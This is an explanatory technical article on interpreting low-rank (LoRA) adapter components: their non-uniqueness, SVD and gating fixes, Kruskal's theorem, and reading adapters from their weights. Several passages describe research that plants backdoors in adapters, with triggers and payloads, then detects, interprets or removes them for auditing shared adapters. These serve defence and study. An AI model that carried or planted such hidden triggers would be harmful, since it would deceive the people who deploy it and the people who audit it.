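# Interpreting parameter-efficient adapters: whether low-rank components reveal what they respond to

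## What a low-rank adapter is and what interpreting one would mean

A parameter-efficient adapter is a small set of trained parameters that alters how a large neural network behaves without changing its original weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds an update made of a few simple pieces to selected weight matrices. Because there are so few pieces, a researcher can examine each one and propose what it does, for example that one responds to arithmetic or that another matters only for high-resolution images. Interpreting an adapter means making such claims and testing whether they are true.

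### The update and its components

A neural network passes vectors (lists of numbers) through a series of layers. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector at each layer, and much of the computation consists of multiplying such a vector x by a weight matrix W. Pretraining sets the weights using a large body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each job needs its own copy of the model. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes.

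Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to keep W frozen, so that training never touches it, and to learn only an addition to it:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

The adapted layer computes Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)BA. The matrix A has r rows, B has r columns, and r, the rank, is small. A square W with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it trains 65,536. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two types of attention matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The constant α sets the strength of the update. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α and much less on the rank. (That paper writes the product as AB; the order varies between papers.) Training starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the adapted model at first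 behaves exactly like the original.

The product BA can also be written as a sum, and this form is the one that invites interpretation:

ΔWx = (α/r) [ b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x) ]

Each term is a component with a read direction aᵢ, which is a row of A, and a write direction bᵢ, which is a column of B. The dot product aᵢ·x is the component activation, which measures how far the input points along the read direction. The component adds its write direction, scaled by this activation, to the layer's output. A component therefore always writes along the same line, and the input determines only the size and sign of what it adds.

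A component's input is an internal vector, not a piece of text, so a claim about text also involves everything the model did to the text before that layer. Its write direction also may not act close to the model's output. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that components on some matrices write directly into the residual stream, the running vector that all later layers read. Components on other matrices, such as the attention queries, reach it only through the frozen model's own computation.

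### Why a plain component responds to almost everything

Take a component in two dimensions with read direction (0.6, 0.8) and write direction (1, −2), and set α/r to 1.

| Input x | Component activation | What the component adds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, −1.2) |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0.8, −1.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 1.2) |

The component responds to (1, 0), but it responds more strongly to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Someone who tried only (1, 0) might report that the component responds to the first coordinate and miss the stronger response to the second. Only inputs at a right angle to the read direction give zero, and those lie on a single line. About 94% of all directions in the plane give an activation larger than 0.1 in size. A negative activation, as in the last row of the table, means that the component pushes the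 output the opposite way, not that it is "off".

In real models, a read direction gives a sizeable activation on nearly every token if it overlaps with the part that activation vectors have in common. This common part is large enough that *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an average activation before measuring how well a text matches a direction. If activation vectors were random, most activations would be negligible, though seldom exactly zero, because two unrelated random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

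*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the vectors that a trained adapter added on the last 20 tokens of a training example with those it added on 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair among the 40 had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, meaning that the two vectors pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Knowing that the adapter added a vector in its usual direction therefore doesn't tell us what the adapter is for. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the adapter may still have added much longer vectors on one text than on the other.

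A plain component has no threshold. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) shows this by deriving LoRA from conditional steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations with a strength that depends on the input. Conditional steering includes a function that can filter out weak matches. Setting that function to the identity gives LoRA, so even weak matches pass through.

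The claim "this component responds to X" is therefore incomplete without "more than to Y". Huang and colleagues made such a comparison when they trained adapters to tell factual from non-factual tokens in summaries. They measured how well the read directions separated the two groups, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their method scored 0.75 on average, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same task scored 0.63. Without that baseline, a score of 0.63 could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a factuality detector. Searching widely makes this kind of mistake more likely. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text-based game, and found that for every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in some combination of layer, direction and sign.

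A low-rank component has no threshold, but the nonlinear layers after it can turn a smooth difference in its activation into a behaviour that is either present or absent. An adapter can therefore behave very selectively even though none of its components is ever off.

Other adapter families raise the same questions with small differences. Bottleneck adapters are extra layers inserted into the frozen model, with a nonlinearity between reading and writing, so their units can have a real off state. *ReFT*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, introduced representation fine-tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns edits to the hidden vectors at chosen token positions. One version, DiReFT, computes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), which is LoRA applied to a hidden vector h with an added constant b. The rows of W₁ are the read directions, the rows of W₂ are the write directions, and b shifts the point at which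 an activation is zero.

### Four claims that need different evidence

A claim like "this component handles legal text" can mean at least four things, and people often establish one of them and then speak as if they had established them all.

An interpretation may be a claim about what activates the component. The evidence is a record of the component's activations over many inputs, with a comparison of the kind just described. A component's read direction does the same arithmetic as a linear probe, a model that researchers train to predict some property from an activation vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) treats components this way. But unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a chosen property, a component is learned by training on a task, so its label is a guess made afterwards.

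An interpretation may instead be a claim about when the component is switched on. Some adapters multiply each activation by a gate, a number that can depend on the input or on a condition variable such as image resolution. The component then contributes gate × activation × write direction. A gate near 1 at high resolution shows that the component is available for those images, but it still adds almost nothing if its activation on them is close to zero. Plain LoRA fixes every gate at 1, so this kind of claim does not apply to it.

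The sentence may also be about what the component does to the output. Testing that requires an intervention, most commonly ablation, which means setting the component to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. What activates a component often doesn't match its effect on the output. The best evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took the words that a feature's write direction points to, then measured how often those words also activated the feature and how far amplifying the feature made the model produce them. Features rarely scored high on both measures. One feature activated reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful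 and at high strength made the model repeat "school". Another, whose write direction points to "hair", scored zero on the activation measure, yet amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) similarly reports that written descriptions of features based on activating inputs predicted activations better, while those based on outputs predicted effects better, often by wide margins.

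There is reason to expect the gap in adapters too, because nothing in LoRA training ties bᵢ to aᵢ. An SAE, by contrast, is trained to reproduce its own input, which pushes it somewhat toward writing what it reads. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) treats the low-rank code that an adapter computes and the directions in which the code may write as separate questions. Huang and colleagues found a mismatch between reading and writing in trained adapters. Two of their comparison methods, both of which learn from whole responses rather than single tokens, had read directions that only weakly separated factual from non-factual tokens, yet pushing the model along their write directions could still change how factual its summaries were.

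Backdoors, behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears in the input, illustrate this distinction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 rank-one adapters, each with a trigger and a payload of related words that the trigger releases. To interpret the adapters' read and write directions, they used a language model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction. Where the trigger was a topic word such as "Norway", 69% of the texts generated from the read direction named it, and 85% of those generated from the write direction contained a payload word. The rate was at most 2% for another adapter's trigger or payload, so these matches are specific. The figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because a direction and its negative are equally valid readings and the scores use whichever names the target better. Counting both signs, the 69% falls to 35%. Where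 the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts from the read direction named it, although those adapters were selective, releasing their payload on 95% of trigger prompts and on 0.1% of other codes.

Last, the sentence assumes that the component is the right unit to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, treats splitting a network into parts as a separate step that comes before describing the parts and testing the descriptions. Neurons, the obvious choice, turned out to be poor units because many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the same criticism of parameters and attention heads. A good unit in this sense is monosemantic, meaning that a single describable kind of input activates it. Ward and colleagues had a language model judge the components of their adapter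 by that standard, and it rated 22% as cleanly monosemantic, roughly the rate for ordinary neurons. They then trained an SAE on the activations of all 448 components together, and 62% of its features met the standard. Since the adapter and data were the same, many of the components that look unclear may reflect clear features spread over several components.

A convincing description of a component does not establish what the component responds to either. According to the review, the examples that most strongly activate a direction often suggest a plausible explanation even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. The problem is worse for adapters, because at any rank above one, a different set of components can produce exactly the same update.

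### What people want the readings for

The most pressing use of adapter interpretation is auditing. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and people often merge them into a model after little more than a quick check. Running the adapted model on test inputs is a weak defence against a backdoor when the tester doesn't know what triggers it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies adapters from statistics of their weights, and its detector made no errors on its test adapters. The detector only classifies an adapter as a whole, so an auditor who wants to know what the trigger is, or what behaviour it causes, still needs claims about what activates the adapter's components and what effects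 they have.

Others want to learn what fine-tuning taught the model. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over billions of weights, and Hu and colleagues hoped that a low-rank update would be easier to study. Ward and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter with less than 0.03% as many parameters as its 32-billion-parameter base model. It recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks, and they used its activations to study what the model had learned. They have weaker evidence about the effects of the adapter's components. Ablating components changed the model's output, most of all in the middle and late layers, but attempts to steer the model along the same directions were inconclusive and had no noticeable effect until the activation was more than 50 times its normal level. These findings may also not apply to full fine-tuning. He and colleagues cite work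 in which LoRA shifts a model's word choices less than full fine-tuning does, so an adapter shows how a small update solved the task, while a full fine-tune may have solved it differently.

The third use is removing an unwanted behaviour, for which the description can matter little. Masiak and colleagues changed the adapter to set negative activations to zero and keep only the largest few at each token, so components can be fully off. They planted a backdoor, searched for a set of components responsible for it, and ablated that set, which removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out trigger prompts. They did this without describing what any single component responds to, but they had to know the trigger to run the search.

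## Checking whether an adapter's components are uniquely defined

An adapter file stores two matrices, A and B, but the model uses only their product. When the rank is above one, infinitely many other pairs of matrices have the same product, and each pair gives a different list of components. Labels for the components in the file therefore describe one of many possible lists, unless something about the adapter rules out the others.

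### One update, many sets of components

Let M be any invertible r × r matrix. Its inverse M⁻¹ undoes it, so M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Putting M⁻¹M between B and A therefore changes nothing:

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The matrices MA and BM⁻¹ form an adapter with the same rank and exactly the same update. (Both adapters have the same constant α/r, so it is left out here.) But the new read directions, the rows of MA, are mixtures of the old read directions, and the new write directions, the columns of BM⁻¹, are mixtures of the old write directions. On an input x, the component activations are MAx instead of Ax.

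For example, let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. Then M⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

| | Original factors | Factors rewritten with M |
|---|---|---|
| Read directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Write directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) |
| Activations on the input (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
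| Output | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Output with component 1 ablated | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both files hold the same adapter, but a researcher with the original file would report that component 1 responds to this input, and one with the rewritten file would report that it doesn't. Ablation doesn't resolve the disagreement, because removing component 1 changes the output with the original file but not with the rewritten one.

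The disagreement has no upper limit. Changing the upper-right entry of M to 100 makes each of the two components about 70 times as large as the whole update, which is possible because they almost cancel when added. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves more generally that, depending on the choice of M, deleting one component can change the update by any amount at or above the update's smallest nonzero singular value (a measure of size explained below).

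A diagonal M doesn't mix components. It only stretches each read direction and shrinks the matching write direction, so each component's overall effect stays the same. But the size of its activations changes, so "component 3 activates twice as strongly as component 5" has no meaning until someone fixes the lengths of the read directions. The gradients also change, which affects the many methods that rank parts of a model by gradient size. Kim proves that rescaling alone can put such scores in any order.

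Kim also suggests rewriting the model with a transformation that should preserve its function, confirming that the outputs match numerically, and then checking whether the importance scores and the decisions based on them have changed. In six trained LoRA adapters, as in the other models Kim examined, the predictions stayed the same but the gradients and decisions changed. In a test on attention heads rather than adapter components, two equivalent versions of one text classifier led a gradient-based method to prune different heads, 4 out of 22, and the pruned models scored 51% and 95%. That was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, so it isn't typical. A written interpretation can be checked the same way, by rewriting the adapter with a random M, repeating the labelling, and comparing the results.

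Claims about which inputs the adapter ignores entirely, or which vectors it can write, pass this check automatically because M does not change the update. *AltLoRA*, a 2025 paper on training methods discussed below, relies on the fact that M does not change the spaces the factors span. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the freedom to choose M accounts for r² of the adapter's parameters, or 64 of the 65,536 in the rank-8 adapter described earlier. Those 64 make almost no difference to what the adapter can learn, but they are enough to leave all eight components undetermined.

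### Ways to remove the freedom, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train at rank one. M is then a single nonzero number, and only the component's scale and sign remain undetermined. But one direction then has to carry everything the adapter learns about that weight matrix. Masiak and colleagues conclude that the activations of such a component mix several meanings by construction, citing the low share of monosemantic components that Ward and colleagues found. This seems too strong for adapters that learn only one thing, because a rank-one component has to mix meanings only if there are several things to learn from the training data. The rank-one backdoor adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues each had a single trigger, and many of their read directions did point to it.

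A second remedy works on any existing adapter. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an update as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In the SVD of ΔW, the read directions v are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions u. The singular values σ are non-negative, are listed from largest to smallest, and give the size of each piece. The SVD depends only on ΔW, so every pair of factors with the same product gives the same result.

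Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute the SVD of the update BA without building the full matrix. They use QR decompositions to write B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one, and each R is r × r. The update is then Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ, so an SVD of the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ gives the SVD of the full update. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, their formulas give roughly half a million operations, against 134 million for working on the full update. They needed a standard form so that they could train a network to predict an adapter's properties from its weights, and the SVD works well for comparing whole adapters.

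One weakness of the SVD for interpreting single components is that it returns perpendicular directions, while nothing about fine-tuning makes the useful directions perpendicular. Suppose an adapter reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0) for one topic, and reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1) for another. The two read directions overlap, so the SVD can't return them. Its first component reads their sum and writes equally to both outputs, and its second reads their difference and writes to the two outputs with opposite signs. A researcher would describe these components as "either topic" and "one topic rather than the other", although the adapter was built with a separate component for each topic.

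The other weakness is that tied singular values don't determine unique singular directions. In the identity example both singular values are 1, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid SVD. The original axes give activations of 1 and −1 on the input (1, −1), while axes turned by 45 degrees give 0 and √2. When singular values nearly tie, a small change to the update can turn the directions a lot. For example, an update with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its singular directions. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries changes the update by about 1% and turns those directions by 32 degrees. Two training runs could therefore produce nearly identical updates with very different singular components.

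Masiak and colleagues' TopKLoRA removes the freedom to mix components by adding two steps to the adapter, which zero negative activations (ReLU) and keep only the k largest. On the input (1, −1), the original factors give activations (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), and the output is (1, 0). The rewritten factors give activations (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and the output is zero. The two sets of factors therefore no longer describe the same adapter. Reordering the components still doesn't change the adapter, but stretching them by different amounts does, because the top-k step compares their sizes. Masiak and colleagues conclude that the only remaining freedom is to reorder the components and rescale them all by the same positive factor.

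The top-k step doesn't always make the components unique. Suppose that k is 2 and four components form two mirror-image pairs, where the members of a pair have opposite read directions and opposite write directions. At most one member of each pair is positive on any input, so the top-k step never discards an active component. The adapter then computes an ordinary rank-two update, whose components can be mixed without changing the result. A trained adapter is unlikely to contain exact mirror pairs, but it would be worth checking for approximate ones. More generally, this approach can't make the components unique in an adapter that has already been trained as plain LoRA. An adapter with a top-k step also can't be merged into the frozen weights, because it no longer adds a fixed matrix.

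Another approach keeps plain LoRA and changes the training objective. In *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) train with random noise on A and B, using the same noise level for all the numbers in a component. Components that the task doesn't need become noisy, and the method prunes them. They prove that, in a version of this setup, a rewriting that preserves the form of the noise can mix only components with equal noise levels. If all the levels differ, it can only reorder the components and flip their signs.

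To test the result, they added the learned components back one at a time, least noisy first, and measured how much of the total update they had recovered. This order recovered the update much faster than random orders did and came close to the best possible order, which the SVD provides. This supports the claim that low noise marks the larger components, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would find the same ones. Once training ends and the noise is gone, the average update is again an ordinary product BA, so the preferred components reflect how the adapter was trained rather than what it computes.

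### What gates add

Gates can break the symmetry without ReLU or noise. If the gates depend on a condition s, the update is

ΔW(s) = B diag(g(s)) A

where diag(g(s)) has the gates g₁(s), …, gᵣ(s) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that the rows of A are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and that the same holds for the columns of B. If we rewrite the factors with M and leave the gates as they are, the middle of the product becomes M⁻¹ diag(g(s)) M. This equals diag(g(s)) only if M commutes with diag(g(s)), so that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. For each pair of components i and j, that requires

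Mᵢⱼ (gᵢ(s) − gⱼ(s)) = 0 at every s

So M can mix two components only if their gates agree under every condition. Components with identical gate curves can still mix freely.

With gates of 1 and 0.2, the original update in the 2 × 2 example is [[1, 0], [0, 0.2]] and the rewritten one is [[1, 0.8], [0, 0.2]]. On the input (1, −1), they now give different outputs, (1, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). The new entry, 0.8, is the difference between the two gates. If both gates were 0.5, this entry would be zero and the rewriting would again leave the update unchanged.

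Two components can be separated only if the ratio between their gates changes from one condition to another, so unequal gates are not enough. Suppose the gates are 1 and 0.2 under every condition. We can then absorb the 0.2 into the second write direction, which leaves a plain LoRA adapter, whose components are not uniquely defined. The derivation above left out this case because it allowed only one matching change to B. The same problem arises whenever one gate is a constant multiple of the other, even if both vary. If the second gate is always half the first, the update is the first gate times a fixed matrix, and that matrix can be split into components in infinitely many ways.

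### Kruskal's theorem

In 1977, the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem about three-way arrays which implies that this kind of variation is enough. A matrix is a two-way array of numbers. If we compute ΔW(s) at several conditions and stack the matrices, we get a three-way array, also called a tensor. Each component contributes one term to the tensor, the product of a write direction, a read direction and a gate curve (the list of that gate's values at the chosen conditions).

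The theorem uses a strict notion of rank. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. Write k_A, k_B and k_G for the Kruskal ranks of the read directions, the write directions and the gate curves. The components are unique up to order and scale if

k_A + k_B + k_G ≥ 2r + 2

When A and B both have full rank r, the first two terms add up to 2r, so the gate curves need a Kruskal rank of only 2, which means that no gate is zero throughout and no two gate curves are proportional. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) states this case separately and proves it before the full theorem. This case is also older than the theorem. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) traces a uniqueness result of this kind to a 1970 paper by Richard Harshman, who credited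 it to Robert Jennrich.

The proof works by recovering the components from the updates alone. For simplicity, let A and B be square and invertible, and choose two conditions s and t at which no gate is zero. Then

ΔW(s) ΔW(t)⁻¹ = B diag(g(s)) A A⁻¹ diag(g(t))⁻¹ B⁻¹ = B diag(g(s)/g(t)) B⁻¹

With A cancelled out, the remaining matrix has the columns of B as its eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. The amount by which it stretches each one, its eigenvalue, is the gate ratio gᵢ(s)/gᵢ(t). If all these ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and any other set of components that gives the same updates must have the same write directions. A similar calculation recovers the read directions, and solving a set of linear equations then gives the gates. Because two particular conditions might give some components equal ratios, the proof uses random weighted sums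 of all the conditions, which almost surely give different ratios as long as no two gate curves are proportional. Mathematicians call this method simultaneous diagonalisation because one choice of directions makes all the matrices diagonal.

In the running example, let both gates be 1 at condition t, and let them be 1 and 0.2 at condition s. At t, the original and rewritten adapters have the same update, the identity, so they can't be told apart. At s, the eigenvectors of the original update are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of the rewritten update are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are the write directions in the table. One extra condition is therefore enough to distinguish the two sets of components in this example.

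Rhodes also proves that when some gate curves are proportional, uniqueness fails only within each group of proportional curves. For each group, the updates determine the space that its directions span but not the individual directions. If three of an adapter's eight components share a gate curve, the other five can be studied individually, but those three can only be studied together.

This check is easy because A, B and the gates are on file. It requires computing the ranks of two matrices and comparing every pair of gate curves. Adapters with linearly dependent read or write directions need Kruskal's more general condition, which is NP-hard to verify, meaning no known method is fast on all large cases. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Lovitz and Petrov, 2021) replaces Kruskal ranks with ordinary ranks. In the three-way case, its condition is that for every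 group of n ≥ 2 components, the ranks of the group's read directions, write directions and gate curves add up to at least 2n + 2. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) shows that a computer can check this condition efficiently, and gives the first efficient method for recovering the components whenever it holds.

When components are unique only up to scale, a gate curve has a well-defined shape but an arbitrary height. Doubling a gate and halving the matching write direction leaves the update unchanged, so a gate that peaks at 0.9 doesn't necessarily belong to a more important component than one that peaks at 0.3.

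### When gate curves are nearly equal

Components that meet Kruskal's condition are unique, but a small error in the updates can still greatly change the components recovered from them. Suppose that both gates are 1 at condition t, and 1 and 0.99 at condition s. The curves aren't proportional, so the components are unique. But the original and rewritten updates differ only at s, in a single entry that is 0 in one and 0.01 in the other. An error of that size could change the second recovered write direction from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), which is 45 degrees off. With gates of 1 and 0.2 at s, the same error would turn that direction by less than one degree.

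Vijayaraghavan shows more generally that the method tolerates less error when any two gate curves are close together, after all the curves are scaled to the same length, or when the read or write directions are close to linearly dependent. Some of the instability comes from the method itself. *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (2018) proves that every algorithm that reduces the problem to two matrices, as the sketch above does, is unstable for some range of arrays, even if each of its steps is stable. Simultaneous diagonalisation is therefore risky for computing components, although it is still a good way to prove uniqueness.

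Near-equality matters even when the adapter's weights are on file, with nothing to recover and no measurement error, because the adapter would behave almost the same with very different components. A label for one of them therefore depends on a difference that hardly affects the output and that a new training run or a little rounding could easily reverse. A claim about a single gated component should include the distance from its scaled gate curve to the nearest other one.

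### Does training pick out one set of components?

Training ends with one particular A and B, and the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, might in principle lead to a natural choice. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that scaling A up and B down by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged, makes gradient descent change that product differently at the next step. The same is true of Adam, the most widely used optimiser, and almost all others.

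A training method can be sensitive to the factors without favouring a meaningful set of them. Plain gradient descent is sensitive to stretching but not to rotation. If we rotate the r components before training, they come out rotated in the same way, and the update is the same throughout. Because B starts at zero, only the random starting values of A matter. If these are Gaussian, every rotation of them is equally likely, and so is every rotation of the finished components, so chance determines which one is saved. Adam adjusts each number in A and B separately, so it doesn't have this symmetry and may favour some sets of components over others, but that alone gives no reason to think the favoured sets are easier to interpret.

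*AltLoRA* (2025) describes an optimiser designed so that equivalent factors always produce the same change to the full model. This is meant to stabilise training, but it also removes any way for training to single out one set of components.

The best evidence on the role of chance comes from *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025), which compares adapters trained on Meta's LLaMA2-7B for classification and for summarisation. Adapters that started from the same random A ended with very similar A matrices even when their tasks differed, while those that started from different random values ended with dissimilar A matrices even when the task was the same. The B matrices were more alike. The comparison used angles between the spaces that the matrices span, which no choice of M can change, so the differences between runs weren't just different ways of writing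 the same update. The adapters learned to read from different parts of the input, and each A seems to have stayed fairly close to where it started. Choosing a standard form such as the SVD wouldn't fix this, because it only removes differences between factors of the same update. A researcher should therefore retrain the adapter from a different random start before attributing a read direction to the task.

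### Unique components can still be meaningless

Random values for A, B and a table of gate values will almost certainly satisfy Kruskal's condition. The singular values of a random update will almost certainly all differ, so its SVD will be unique apart from signs. These components are well defined but mean nothing, because no training took place. Masiak and colleagues make the same point about trained rank-one adapters. It also holds for ordinary neurons, which are well defined because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but are often poor units of analysis.

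Gates separate components by the conditions under which each is on, which may have little to do with what the components read. Suppose an image model must handle fine hair and small print at high resolution, but neither at low resolution. If the adapter has one component for high resolutions, that component will be unique but will have to handle both. If it has two components with the same gate curve, one could handle hair and the other print, but any mixture of the two would fit the updates equally well.

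A description can be true even if its components aren't unique. In the second case, the two components may together handle fine detail at high resolution. A researcher could test that by ablating both, since the result doesn't depend on how they are mixed, but couldn't say which of the two handles the print.

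## Reading an adapter from its weights alone

An auditor who downloads an adapter usually has its weights and the base model, but not the training data. Researchers have used the weights to classify adapters, search for hidden concepts and watch for unusual inputs. Some of these methods use only the weights, while others use them to decide what to measure when the model runs.

### From the update to candidate meanings

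The usual procedure starts with the SVD of each update and takes the right singular vectors v as read directions and the left singular vectors u as write directions. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, give the formula behind this reading. For an input x,

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ·x)²

The left side is the squared length of what the adapter adds. The adapter doesn't respond to an input at right angles to every v, so the right singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the input directions it can respond to at that layer. The corresponding left singular vectors span everything it can add to the layer's output.

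The next step is to compare these directions with vectors whose meaning is known, such as token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), the output vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens, or activations from test prompts. Both vectors have to belong to the same space. In a standard transformer, only one side of each adapted matrix faces the residual stream:

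| Adapted matrix | What it reads | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query or key | Residual stream | Vectors that set how strongly tokens attend to each other |
| Attention value | Residual stream | The attention head, then the output matrix |
| Attention output | Results of the attention heads | Residual stream |
| First matrix of an MLP block | Residual stream | Neurons |
| Last matrix of an MLP block | Neurons | Residual stream |

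A query update doesn't write to the residual stream, so listing the vocabulary words closest to its write direction would be meaningless. Models normalise the residual stream before most matrices read it, and many also multiply each entry by a learned number. The read direction needs the same multiplication before being compared with residual-stream vectors. Token embeddings are the best reference in the earliest layers, where the residual stream still resembles them, and output vectors are best in the last layers.

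Some matches will look good by chance. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the best match between a random direction and 150,000 random token vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.07, several times the typical value for a single pair.

Adapters also have a lot in common, which can hide what is specific to one of them. *From LoRA to Language* examines adapters made by a hypernetwork, a network that converts a document into adapter weights. Each document taught a skill, such as reviewing code. The updates for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and subtracting the average update left 11.6% of their total squared size. For each adapter, the researchers then listed the 40 vocabulary words that the remaining write directions pointed to most strongly. Of these words, 73% appeared in the adapter's own document and 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures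 were 40% and 8%.

This is a good result, but it may depend on the hypernetwork, which makes all its adapters the same way. The ALFWorld adapters in the same paper came from ordinary training, and in those almost any command word ranked first somewhere. The subtraction also requires a collection of comparable adapters, which an auditor with only one adapter doesn't have.

### Classifying a whole adapter

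Han and colleagues trained a network, W2T, to predict properties of adapters from their singular vectors and singular values, without running the adapted model. They built large collections of adapters whose training data they knew, and held back a tenth of each collection for testing. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data for each adapter | Adapters | Properties predicted | Score |
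|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 0.90 |
| One photograph of a bird | 11,788 | 312 attributes of the bird | 0.74 |
| One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 0.61 |

W2T did poorly on the emotion task, scoring under 6% on macro-F1, which averages performance over the 28 emotions and penalises both missed and false labels. When Han and colleagues gave the network the raw factors instead of the SVD, its performance on the celebrity adapters fell close to that of methods that ignore the fact that different factors can produce the same weight update.

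W2T also predicted how well 10,000 adapters would answer school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. This may be easier than it sounds, because the adapters differed in learning rate and length of training. Both affect the size of an update, so size alone could largely indicate whether training had worked.

A classifier of this kind can succeed even if no component has a readable meaning. Suppose adapters trained on smiling faces differ from the others in 100 independent measurements of their weights, each by 0.3 standard deviations. The best guess from any one measurement would be right 56% of the time, but the best guess from the sum of all 100 would be right 93% of the time. W2T combines components from every adapted matrix into one vector before making a prediction, so a correct prediction of "grey hair" doesn't imply that any single component represents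 grey hair.

*From LoRA to Language* shows that identifying an adapter from its weights is much easier than explaining it. A network that read only the weights picked the right document for all 37 test adapters from among 237 candidates. The researchers then trained other networks to turn the weights into a written document. The best of these covered 22.7% of the original document's key instructions, almost the same as the 22.5% it covered when given the wrong adapter. The researchers estimate that the weights contributed about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, while naming one of the 11,000 training skills takes about 13 bits.

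A writer that ran the adapter inside its base model did much better, covering 43.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 1.3% with the wrong one. But those adapters came from a hypernetwork trained to store the document. Adapters are more commonly trained only to behave as a document prescribes, and on those the same approach recovered 1–2%.

### Searching for an undisclosed concept

People who share image-generation adapters don't always say what they trained them to draw. Qiu and colleagues' method, SCOPE, looks for a text prompt that reveals it. SCOPE inspects the adapter only where the prompt determines its input, which is in the text encoder and in the key and value matrices that the image generator applies to the encoded text. At each place, it keeps the two right singular vectors with the largest singular values.

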